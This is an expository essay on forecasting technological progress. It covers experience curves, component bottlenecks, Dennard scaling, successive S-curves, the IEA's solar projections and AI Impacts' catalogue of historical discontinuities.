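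Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that nuclear construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least twofold in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. Liu and colleagues attribute China's lower costs to domestic supply chains, stable regulation and state financing. If they are right, the way the United States built reactors, rather than a physical limit, drove up its costs.

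Researchers dispute the international evidence. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) criticized earlier studies for covering only 26 percent of the world's reactors and concentrating on two countries. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively and of relying on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Liu and colleagues also use overnight costs. But Chinese reactors take five to six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones, so including interest would probably widen China's advantage. A more serious weakness is that hardly anyone has independently verified the Chinese figures, as Eash-Gates and colleagues note.

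### Why the most constrained component sets the pace

Coal prices and safety rules come from outside the design. A technology can also have parts that resist improvement because of how they fit together. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of this. A product has n components, each with its own cost, and changing one component forces changes in others. A larger battery, for instance, may need a stronger frame. Improvement happens by trial and error:

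1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component that a change to it would affect, including itself. Call their number d.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of these d components.
4. If their combined cost is lower than before, keep the whole redesign. Otherwise reject all of it.

The last rule makes connected designs hard to improve. A redesign that makes one component much cheaper still fails if it raises the combined cost of its neighbors by more. Suppose that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and that every component already costs a tenth of that maximum. Then one attempt in 10 succeeds when d is 1, one in 50 when d is 2, and about one in 940 when d is 4.

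If every component affects the same number of others, the total cost eventually follows a power law in the number of attempts, t:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γd = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 percent, a common figure in real experience curves. The number of components, n, has no effect on this long-run rate, so a product with a thousand independent parts can improve faster than one with ten parts that all affect one another.

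In real designs, some components are connected to more components than others. A component's cost can fall when engineers redesign it or another component that affects it. The easiest of these redesigns is the one that changes the fewest components. McNerney and colleagues count how many components that redesign changes, and they do this for each component in the design. The largest of these counts, d*, replaces d in the formula.

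For example, suppose the easiest way to improve one component disturbs four components, while for every other component it disturbs two. With γ = 1, a thousand times as many attempts cut the cost of the others to about 3 percent of its earlier level, but cut the cost of the first only to about 18 percent. That component eventually makes up most of the total cost, so the cost of the whole product falls at its rate. In simulations with a single bottleneck, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. When several components were equally slow, their ups and downs averaged out and progress was steadier.

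In this model, unlike the fixed-cost example, every component's cost can approach zero, so a bottleneck changes the slope of the trend without ending it. The model also assumes that engineers search blindly and never rearrange the design to make a component less dependent on others. Engineers who can rearrange it this way may remove the bottleneck.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether more interconnected technologies improve more slowly. They had no direct measure of the connections, so they counted six word stems in about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 fields. The stems, such as "prevent," "undesir" and "overcom," tend to appear where an inventor describes one part causing trouble for another. Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of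 the word count was 0.56, so the count explains about 31 percent of the variation in rates. When they repeated the test on random halves of the sample, the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81. These results moderately support the model, though the word count is a rough proxy for the connections.

They also cite an engineering explanation for why chips improve faster than engines. A chip handles information at very low power, so designers can isolate its components from one another. An engine has to transfer large amounts of power between its parts, which makes their designs depend on one another and produces side effects such as heat.

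### Predicting speed and predicting duration

Several features help predict how fast a technology will improve, including its connectedness and the size of a single unit. In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) distinguish "granular" technologies, such as solar panels, which are small, cheap per unit and easy to replicate, from "lumpy" ones, such as nuclear plants. In a summary for The Next Web (2021), they report that costs fall about twice as much per doubling of experience for the smaller technologies, which give engineers more chances to experiment. *Figure 5.15* from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, charts 41 technologies and shows the same pattern.

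Some of that difference may have other causes. The University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020) describes the research behind the chart and cautions that the technologies were at different stages of maturity. Many of the underlying studies also looked only at total cost and did not examine what had lowered it.

Patents give more precise estimates. Singh and colleagues used a measure called centrality, which counts how often a patent lies on the chains of citations linking other patents. Across 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, average centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate. The researchers used this relationship to estimate rates for 1,757 fields, from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 229 percent for a type of network software. The highest estimates are the least certain, because none of the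 30 measured technologies improved faster than about 65 percent a year.

Individual estimates can be far off even for technologies with good records. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists both measured and estimated rates. For processor chips, the measured rate of 0.36 a year on a logarithmic scale is close to the estimate of 0.44, but for electronic computation the measured rate is 0.33 and the estimate is 1.02. The researchers fitted the formula to these same 30 technologies, so errors for other technologies could be larger. The correlation also doesn't show what causes fast improvement, a warning that *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) gives about its own patent measures.

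All of these studies assign each technology a single rate, so most evidence on how long a trend lasts comes from case histories. The coal record suggests checking how much of the cost lies in parts that don't improve, whether the improving parts are close to a ceiling, and whether the product will have to meet new requirements. Arithmetic justifies the first two checks, provided the forecaster is right about which parts are fixed and where the ceiling is. But cases chosen because their trends ended can't show how often technologies with the same features kept improving. Singh and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which apparent plateaus turned out to be temporary or limited to particular firms.

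McNerney and colleagues' model suggests a better test. Researchers could compare successive designs of one technology to see whether its rate of improvement changed when its components depended more or less on one another. This would show whether a feature of the design can help predict a bend in the trend.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Computer chips provide the clearest example of a physical limit that stopped one trend and spared a closely related one. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

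power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches.

If engineers shrink every length by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor, the capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² falls by a factor of about 2. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as fast. Multiplied together, these changes halve the power each transistor uses. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the power per square millimeter stays the same. For about three decades, this relationship, now known as Dennard scaling, let manufacturers make chips denser and faster without making them much hotter for their size.

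It depended on lowering the voltage, but voltages nearly stopped falling in the mid-2000s, at around one volt. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But even a transistor that is off leaks some current, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, cutting it tenfold requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts. That minimum follows from the temperature and the charge of the electron, and better manufacturing can't lower it in a conventional transistor.

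When the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 and raising the clock speed by the same factor leaves the power per transistor unchanged. But twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimeter doubles with each generation. Manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed because they had no affordable way to remove that much heat.

Intel's Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a growth rate of about 45 percent a year. Extending that trend to 2024 gives about 6,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 6 gigahertz.

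Transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate after the change. In Triulzi and Magee's data, which end in 2006, the number of transistors on a processor chip doubled about every 1.9 years. A 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, which is the same rate of doubling. Part of that increase comes from the H100 being about seven times larger. The number of transistors per square millimeter grew roughly 90-fold, doubling every 2.8 years.

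Transistor counts could keep rising because they depend on how small a pattern a factory can print, which leakage does not limit. Holding the clock speed steady avoided much of the extra heat, and designers limited the rest by switching off idle parts of the chip. They used the additional transistors for more memory and several processors working side by side. This helped programs that could divide their work, but did much less for those that had to run one step at a time.

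In 2004, a forecast that computers would keep improving at the same rate would have been badly wrong for clock speed and nearly right for transistor counts, although the two had risen together for decades. A forecaster could have distinguished them by asking which quantities the heat limit acts on. The equation for heat directly includes clock speed but not the number of transistors a factory can print.

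Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974, long before the trend broke, that leakage would not scale down with the rest of the transistor. They knew the mechanism but could not predict from it when the break would happen, because that depended on how far engineers could lower the voltage first.

### Years left before a known limit

When a limit has a known size, a short calculation gives the time a trend could take to reach it:

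years left = ln(L/Q) / g

A quantity growing at a constant rate reaches its limit in ln(L/Q)/g years, where Q is the quantity today, L is the limit and g is ln(1 + r) for annual growth of r. A quantity that is at 1 percent of its limit and doubles every year reaches it in ln(100)/ln(2), or about 6.6, years.

Coal plants show how much a forecast depends on the choice of limit. Their efficiency rose from about 3 percent to 33 percent in 80 years, so g is about 0.03. A forecaster in 1960 who took 100 percent as the limit would have calculated 37 more years of growth. But a plant that runs on steam can't convert all its heat into electricity. According to the coal study, the thermodynamic limit for typical designs is about 46 percent, which gives 11 years. Friction, heat escaping from the boiler and other losses lower the achievable figure to about 0.7 times that, or 32 percent. That limit leaves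 no more years of growth, and average efficiency did stop rising.

Even the last limit was partly economic. Some American plants reached 40 percent efficiency in the 1960s, and average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan. More efficient plants cost more to build, so the best efficiency for a plant's owner also depended on the price of fuel.

A forecaster can predict the end of a fast trend fairly well even with a rough estimate of the limit, because an error in the limit shifts the date less than it would for a slow trend. If the true limit is ten times higher than estimated, a trend growing at 3 percent a year lasts 78 years longer than forecast, while one growing at 45 percent a year lasts only about six years longer.

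The formula assumes that growth continues at the same percentage rate until it reaches the limit, but most trends slow down first. On a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, the quantity is about half the ceiling on the date the formula gives, and its percentage growth rate has halved. If the limit is right, the straight line must fail by that date at the latest.

If the limit also grows, at a rate h, the time left is ln(L/Q)/(g − h). For a quantity that starts at 1 percent of its limit and doubles every year, a limit that grows by 10 percent a year extends the time from 6.6 years to 7.7. This formula applies to supplies that people can expand, such as the electricity and chips used to train AI. Expanding the supply adds little time unless the supply grows nearly as fast as demand.

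## How successive methods keep a long trend straight

A limit on one method doesn't have to end a trend, because engineers can switch to another. Many long trend lines span several methods, each with its own S-curve. If a new method starts early enough, the best performance available can stay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though every method levels off.

### How the curves add up

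Suppose three methods follow logistic curves, each improving by about 65 percent a year at first. Each later method has ten times the ceiling of the one before and reaches half its ceiling ten years later than its predecessor did. The straight line in the table grows tenfold every ten years, or 26 percent a year.

| Year | Method A (ceiling 100) | Method B (ceiling 1,000) | Method C (ceiling 10,000) | Best available | Straight line |
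|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 7 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 92 | 76 | 6 | 92 | 158 |
| 20 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 | 500 |
| 25 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 924 | 1,581 |
| 30 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 35 | 100 | 999 | 9,241 | 9,241 | 15,811 |
| 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,933 | 9,933 | 50,000 |

Just before each change of method, the best available method falls to a little over half of what the trend line predicts, and then the new method catches up. These dips look small on a chart covering several decades. But there is no fourth method, so by year 40 the best available method reaches only a fifth of what the line predicts.

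A forecaster in year 35 could not tell from past records that this was about to happen. A fourth method on the same schedule would have reached about 7,600 by then, still behind method C, so the records would be identical with or without it. To find out whether a fourth method exists, the forecaster would have to look at methods that are not yet the best.

The slope of the line depends on how much each method raises the ceiling and how often a new method arrives. If each ceiling were only three times the last, the trend would grow by about 12 percent a year instead of 26. Growth would also slow to about 12 percent if new methods arrived every twenty years instead of every ten.

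For the trend to continue, a successor must already work by the time the current method slows down, even if it is still worse than that method. Somebody also needs a reason to pay for developing it. And the same measure has to describe what people want from both methods.

The change from one method to the next can be untidy, as it was with computer monitors. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared cathode-ray tubes with liquid crystal displays (LCDs) by screen resolution. LCDs first overtook the tubes in 1996, fell behind again for a few years and took a decisive lead in 2001. They were also much more compact, an advantage that does not appear on a chart of resolution.

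### The airspeed record

The airspeed record followed this pattern for six decades and then stopped. A French Deperdussin monoplane reached 204 kilometers per hour in 1913, and a British Supermarine seaplane reached 655 in 1931, so the record grew by almost 7 percent a year. It then grew by less than 2 percent a year until April 1939, when a Messerschmitt reached 755.

Propellers were near their limit. The blade tips move faster than the aircraft because they rotate as well as travel forward. As the tips approach the speed of sound, they create shock waves that waste the engine's power. In 2017 a heavily modified P-51 Mustang set a speed record for piston-engined aircraft of about 855 kilometers per hour, only 13 percent faster than the Messerschmitt.

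The first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew in August 1939, only four months after the Messerschmitt's record. It was slower than the best propeller planes, but the war gave governments a reason to pay for better jets. A British Gloster Meteor raised the record to 976 kilometers per hour in November 1945. In July 1976 an American spy plane, the Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, reached 3,530 kilometers per hour, which is still the record.

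From 1913 to 1976, the speed record grew by an average of 4.6 percent a year. Extending that trend to 2026 gives about 34,000 kilometers per hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

The physical obstacle was heat. When an aircraft brings the air in front of it nearly to rest, the air warms to roughly

T₀ = T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. The Blackbird flew at about 3.3 times the speed of sound through air at about −56°C, or 217 kelvins. The formula gives 695 kelvins, or about 420°C, and the engine's compressor could only take air up to 427°C. At one and a half times that speed, the air would reach roughly 1,000°C.

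Astral Codex Ten describes the last engines in the sequence as ramjets, which have no compressor. The Blackbird's engines worked partly like ramjets at high speed, but they were turbojets and still had a compressor in the path of the hot air. The limit of about 3,500 kilometers per hour therefore applied to that kind of engine and not to aircraft in general.

The American X-15, a rocket plane, had already gone faster, reaching 7,274 kilometers per hour in 1967, nine years before the Blackbird's record. Its flight did not count as a record because a bomber carried it into the air, and the rules require an aircraft to take off under its own power. It was also a poor replacement for a jet, because it burned all its fuel in about a minute and a half.

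By the 1970s there was little reason to pay for faster aircraft. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and missiles had made very fast bombers less useful. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed much of the market for fast airliners. The slowdown could not have been predicted from the trend line alone, but Astral Codex Ten argues that a good engineer could have calculated the top speed of the last engines and a good economist could have predicted that no country would fund the next ones.

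### Speech recognition before and after neural networks

Progress in speech recognition stalled at a conceptual obstacle and then resumed. Researchers measure it by word error rate, a system's mistakes as a percentage of the words spoken. A standard test uses Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. IBM's error rate on such conversations fell from 43 percent in 1995 to about 15 percent in 2004.

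Progress then slowed so much that in 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued in his essay *Rest in Peas* that speech recognition had stopped improving years earlier, far short of human accuracy.

In the systems of that time, a hidden Markov model tracked which sounds were likely to follow which. A Gaussian mixture model, a statistical description of each sound, scored how well each short slice of audio matched that sound. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu, then at Microsoft, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network of many layers and kept the hidden Markov model. On one Switchboard test, the error rate fell from 23.6 percent to 16.1 percent. Both figures come from simplified systems that process each recording only once, which is why the first is higher than IBM's result from 2004.

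*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a 2012 survey by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, compares the older method with a neural network. The older method, trained on 2,000 hours of speech, got 17.1 percent of words wrong. The neural network did better with only 309 hours. More data helped the older method, but more than six times as much was not enough to match the better method. By 2016, Microsoft had an error rate of 5.8 percent on the same test, about the same as professional transcribers.

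Forecasters could have seen the successor, neural networks, before it took over. Researchers had tried neural networks on speech since the 1980s, and faster graphics chips later made it practical to train larger ones. In 2009 a team in Toronto used a deep network to beat other methods on TIMIT, a small test of recognizing individual speech sounds. But researchers had also proposed many other replacements that never displaced the old method, so a forecaster in 2009 would have had to guess that this one would also work on telephone conversations.

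### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

If a forecaster could read a method's ceiling from its early progress, they would know when it needed a successor. The logistic formula, Y(t) = L / (1 + a · e^(−bt)), shows why this rarely works. Early on, a · e^(−bt) is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula is approximately

Y(t) ≈ (L/a) · e^(bt)

This is an ordinary exponential. It depends on the ratio of the ceiling L to a, so doubling both leaves the early curve almost unchanged. We can estimate the ratio and the growth rate from the data, but the data contain very little information about the ceiling.

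For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and b = 0.3. After ten years it reaches 17. A forecaster who has measured it every two years without error tries fitting curves with different ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Largest miss in years 0–10 | Forecast for year 20 | Forecast for year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2% | 46 | 50 |
| 100 (correct) | 0% | 80 | 99 |
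| 1,000 | 3.0% | 234 | 841 |
| None | 3.4% | 297 | 5,047 |

All four curves pass within 3.5 percent of every measurement, but by year 30 the highest forecast is about 100 times the lowest. Perfect measurements would still show which curve is right, but real ones are much noisier. In the cost records, a technology improving this fast typically has random shocks of more than 20 percent a year.

The ceiling becomes easier to estimate near the midpoint of the curve, where the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its original value. In this example, that happens after about 15 years, when the quantity has grown 50-fold and can double only once more.

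Knowing how a technology works can help in predicting its limits, but engineers also misjudge them. The business scholar Clayton Christensen studied the disk drive industry in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Drives read and wrote data with heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and engineers expected to reach a limit on how densely these heads could pack data. IBM began replacing them with thin-film heads in 1979. Some other manufacturers kept improving ferrite heads and reached far higher densities with them than their competitors had.

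Christensen concluded that the curve flattened at different points for different firms, and that predicting a method had matured could itself cause the flattening. A company that expects a method to stall moves its engineers to something else, so the old method stops improving there. A plateau in one company's products is therefore weak evidence that the method has reached its limit. The firms that switched early also did not gain a strategic advantage.

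### How well S-curves forecast

Sood and colleagues tested their stepwise model, Step and Wait, on 25 technologies from six markets. For each technology, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. The model uses a technology's own history and data on the other technologies to estimate the size of the technology's next step and how long the wait before it will be.

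The researchers fitted Step and Wait and competing models, including three kinds of S-curve, to all but the last five years of data and then predicted those years. They also tried versions with extra information, such as when the technology appeared and how many rivals it had.

| Model | Assumed path | Median error | Median error with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
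| No change | Flat | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Without extra information, all three S-curves beat the exponential, but assuming no improvement beat all four. The long waits between steps may explain this. The model's estimates of these waits range from about 1 year for magnetic storage to almost 20 for incandescent bulbs, with a median of about 4.5 years. A typical technology would therefore improve only about once in a five-year test, and a flat line would be right for much of that time.

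These results do not show that long trends usually flatten. Sood and colleagues counted incandescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes as separate technologies, so they tested each one's curve separately, whereas a trend for lighting as a whole would continue from one to the other. Five years is also too short to show whether a technology that has stopped improving has reached its limit or is between steps of improvement.

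Step and Wait had the lowest error, alone or tied, on only 10 of the 25 technologies. In the same study, newer technologies tended to improve in larger and more frequent steps, so forecasters who see a method flatten have reason to check what has recently entered the market.

In *Beyond S-curves* (2022), Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues ran a larger test on 148 fields of research, using the number of papers posted each month to an online archive. They fitted S-curves to the first third of each field's record, then to the first two-thirds, and forecast three years ahead each time. They compared these forecasts with those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts from recent values and its own recent errors.

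The median error was similar, at 36 percent for S-curves and 38 percent for ARIMA. But the mean error was 985 percent for S-curves and only 50 percent for ARIMA, because a few S-curve forecasts were wildly wrong. When a field had not yet grown much, the fitting procedure often placed the start of rapid growth right at the end of the data, so the forecast shot upward rather than flattening too early.

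On a smaller set of fields held back for testing, S-curves had a slightly lower median error than ARIMA, both with the first third of the record and with two-thirds of it. Their mean error was enormous with only the first third, but lower than ARIMA's with two-thirds. Glavackij and colleagues point out that an S-curve becomes reliable only after most of the development has happened, when a forecast is less useful. Their data measure how much researchers publish about a subject, which can level off while the technology keeps improving.

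Models that include a technology's components may predict its progress better than a single curve does. Tsai and colleagues describe two studies, one of concrete skyscrapers and one of passenger airplanes, that used equations first developed for interacting animal species. In these equations, progress in a component, such as an aircraft engine, can affect progress in the whole product. The equations predicted the later data better than a logistic or exponential curve in both studies. But as with Step and Wait, the researchers were testing a model they had developed or adapted, and they may have put less effort into the competing models.

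### Solar forecasts that flattened too early

The best-known forecasts that flattened too early come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries on energy. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar capacity the world will install. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations. In edition after edition since 2002, the IEA had to raise its projection because installations had exceeded the previous one.

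A later study examined every edition from 1993 to 2022. According to pv magazine, it found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of renewable electricity, especially solar, were mostly far too low. The same organization forecast a slow trend well but a fast one badly. If installations grow by 25 percent a year and a forecaster expects them to stay level, the forecast is too low by a factor of three after five years.

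Part of the problem is that one of the IEA's scenarios includes only policies that governments have already adopted. It leaves out any future support for solar power, so its projected solar growth tends to flatten even when governments are likely to add more support. The IEA presents its scenarios as ways to explore what would follow from certain assumptions, but readers often treat them as predictions.

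These failures show that the forecasters got the timing wrong, not that solar growth has no ceiling. A forecaster who predicts every year that a trend will level off the next will be wrong many times before being right. Astral Codex Ten makes the same distinction, and objects only to forecasters who assume that the leveling-off is about to begin. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in processor clock speeds from 2004 made the opposite mistake of expecting growth to continue.

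By a rough calculation, solar power's current growth rate must end by the late 2030s, even though earlier forecasts of a slowdown failed. Solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Solar supplied just over 8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. If its output keeps doubling every three years, in about 11 years it will equal all the electricity the world uses now. If total electricity use grows by 3 percent a year, solar output will take about 13 years to match it.

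Growth in solar capacity may already be slowing. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to install 547 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025. The IEA calls this the first fall in more than a decade. The consultancy GlobalData also expects a fall but counts it as the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). The total for 2025 is also uncertain, since the IEA had put it at 605 gigawatts in April.

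The main cause is a change of policy in China, which installed more than 60 percent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Solar producers there now have to sell their electricity on the open market, for much less than before. The research company BloombergNEF expects China to install 37 percent less in 2026 than in 2025. In August it had forecast 649 gigawatts worldwide, but by November it had cut that to 556. So even a forecaster who knew the industry in detail could miss the turn a few months ahead.

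BloombergNEF also sees signs of a more lasting limit. In several large markets, solar plants have to switch off for more hours of the year to avoid overloading the grid, and the electricity they do sell earns less. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect growth to resume in 2027, but slowly. The IEA forecasts 632 gigawatts of new capacity in 2030 and BloombergNEF forecasts 658, both close to the 2025 level.

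These forecasts are nearly as flat as the ones that failed before. According to pv magazine, the existing-policies scenario in the IEA's 2025 outlook had solar installations averaging 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, and the IEA now expects almost the same figure for 2026. One year's agreement is little evidence that the scenario will be right through 2035. But falling prices and overloaded grids give forecasters a specific reason to expect slower growth, and they can check that reason against each year's data. Cheaper batteries could weaken it by letting solar plants store electricity they would otherwise waste.

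## Sudden jumps above the trend

Jet engines and LCD screens both started out worse than the technology they replaced, so the record stayed fairly smooth when they pulled ahead. But sometimes a new method is already far ahead when it first enters the record. The record then jumps, and a forecast based on the old trend line turns out much too low.

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for such jumps in the history of technology. They hoped to learn how likely AI is to advance abruptly.

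### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived:

size = (progress since the last record / earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. If a record doesn't change for a century and then rises all at once to where the old trend would have put it, the size of the jump is zero.

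When the earlier trend is exponential, the calculation uses logarithms. A fourfold improvement equals about 70 years of progress on a trend that grows by 2 percent a year, but only about 4 years on one that grows by 40 percent. A 100-year jump on the faster trend would require an improvement by a factor of about 400 trillion. The method is therefore much more likely to find large discontinuities in slow trends than in fast ones.

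*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends (38 in AI Impacts' own summary). Ten events each equaled more than a century of earlier progress and were "robust," meaning that a researcher judged them clear departures from an established trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
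| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
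| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

Five more events caused robust discontinuities, putting progress between ten and a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to make that surprising.

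The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships were growing linearly or exponentially, it was 400 years early. But the Royal Navy ships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along an even steeper curve, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

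### The telegraph, the airplane and the atomic bomb

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was quicker but barely worked. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours, and President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. The signals were so weak that operators had to repeat and confirm them. One engineer raised the voltage to strengthen them, which ruined the cable's insulation after about 400 messages. A lasting connection came only in 1866.

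The jump of 2,085 years is for a 140-character message, a length that AI Impacts chose somewhat arbitrarily. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship than by the first cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a broader measure, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance. It finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

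People were already using telegraphs on land, which carried messages much faster than any ship. Telegraphs had no effect on the Atlantic record until a cable could reach the other side, and then their whole advantage appeared at once.

Airplanes entered the Atlantic record in the same way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet. Their speed and range improved over the next 16 years, and in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Sixteen years of progress in aircraft appeared in the Atlantic record as a jump of 351 years, which anyone tracking the speed and range of airplanes could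 have predicted.

The first nuclear weapons used a new physical principle, releasing the energy inside atomic nuclei, which is far greater than the energy ordinary explosives release by rearranging the bonds between atoms. Explosives are usually compared by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. This figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. At the old rate of one quadrupling per thousand years, the 1945 increase would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' more exact calculation gives about 7,000 years, and its other ways of drawing the trend all give more than 3,000.

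AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes this jump in explosive power to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The chain reaction starts only when there is enough nuclear fuel in one place, which explains why too little fuel doesn't explode, but not why the explosion is so large.

The first nuclear weapons were also no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that each additional bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,000 for a ton of TNT. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

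No trend line for explosives could have predicted the atomic bomb, but there was some warning from physics. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to believe such weapons were plausible around 1939, six years before the first one exploded.

### Why the share of jumps is not a base rate

Of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' summary, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some from people hoping to collect a reward, and then looked for measures likely to show a jump. Their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* warns that the resulting collection is probably heavily skewed toward large discontinuities.

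Even in this collection, each trend averaged only about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, or about a 1 percent chance per decade.

Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged, mostly from reading the Wikipedia articles, that 12 of them had a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. An AI Impacts investigator replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as plausible big jumps and had confirmed three, which is close to Sempere's guess of a third. But the investigator pointed out that a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so the rate for any one of them would be lower.

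AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI: chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition error rates up to 2012. Neither had a discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. This is only mildly reassuring, because ten years of progress is a very large jump on a fast trend. The image recognition trend was also based on only two years of earlier data.

### What the jumps have in common

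Thresholds have the clearest connection with jumps. Three of the ten large events (the first telegraph cable, the 1919 flight and the 1957 missile) happened when a fast method first became able to cross the Atlantic. For the missile, a jump was unavoidable because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, and can't cross the ocean unless it travels at about 7,000 knots. Grace argues that someone watching rockets improve could plausibly have predicted this. But all three events involve the same ocean, so they don't show how common such thresholds are elsewhere. Thresholds may also be one reason some AI abilities appear late on benchmarks.

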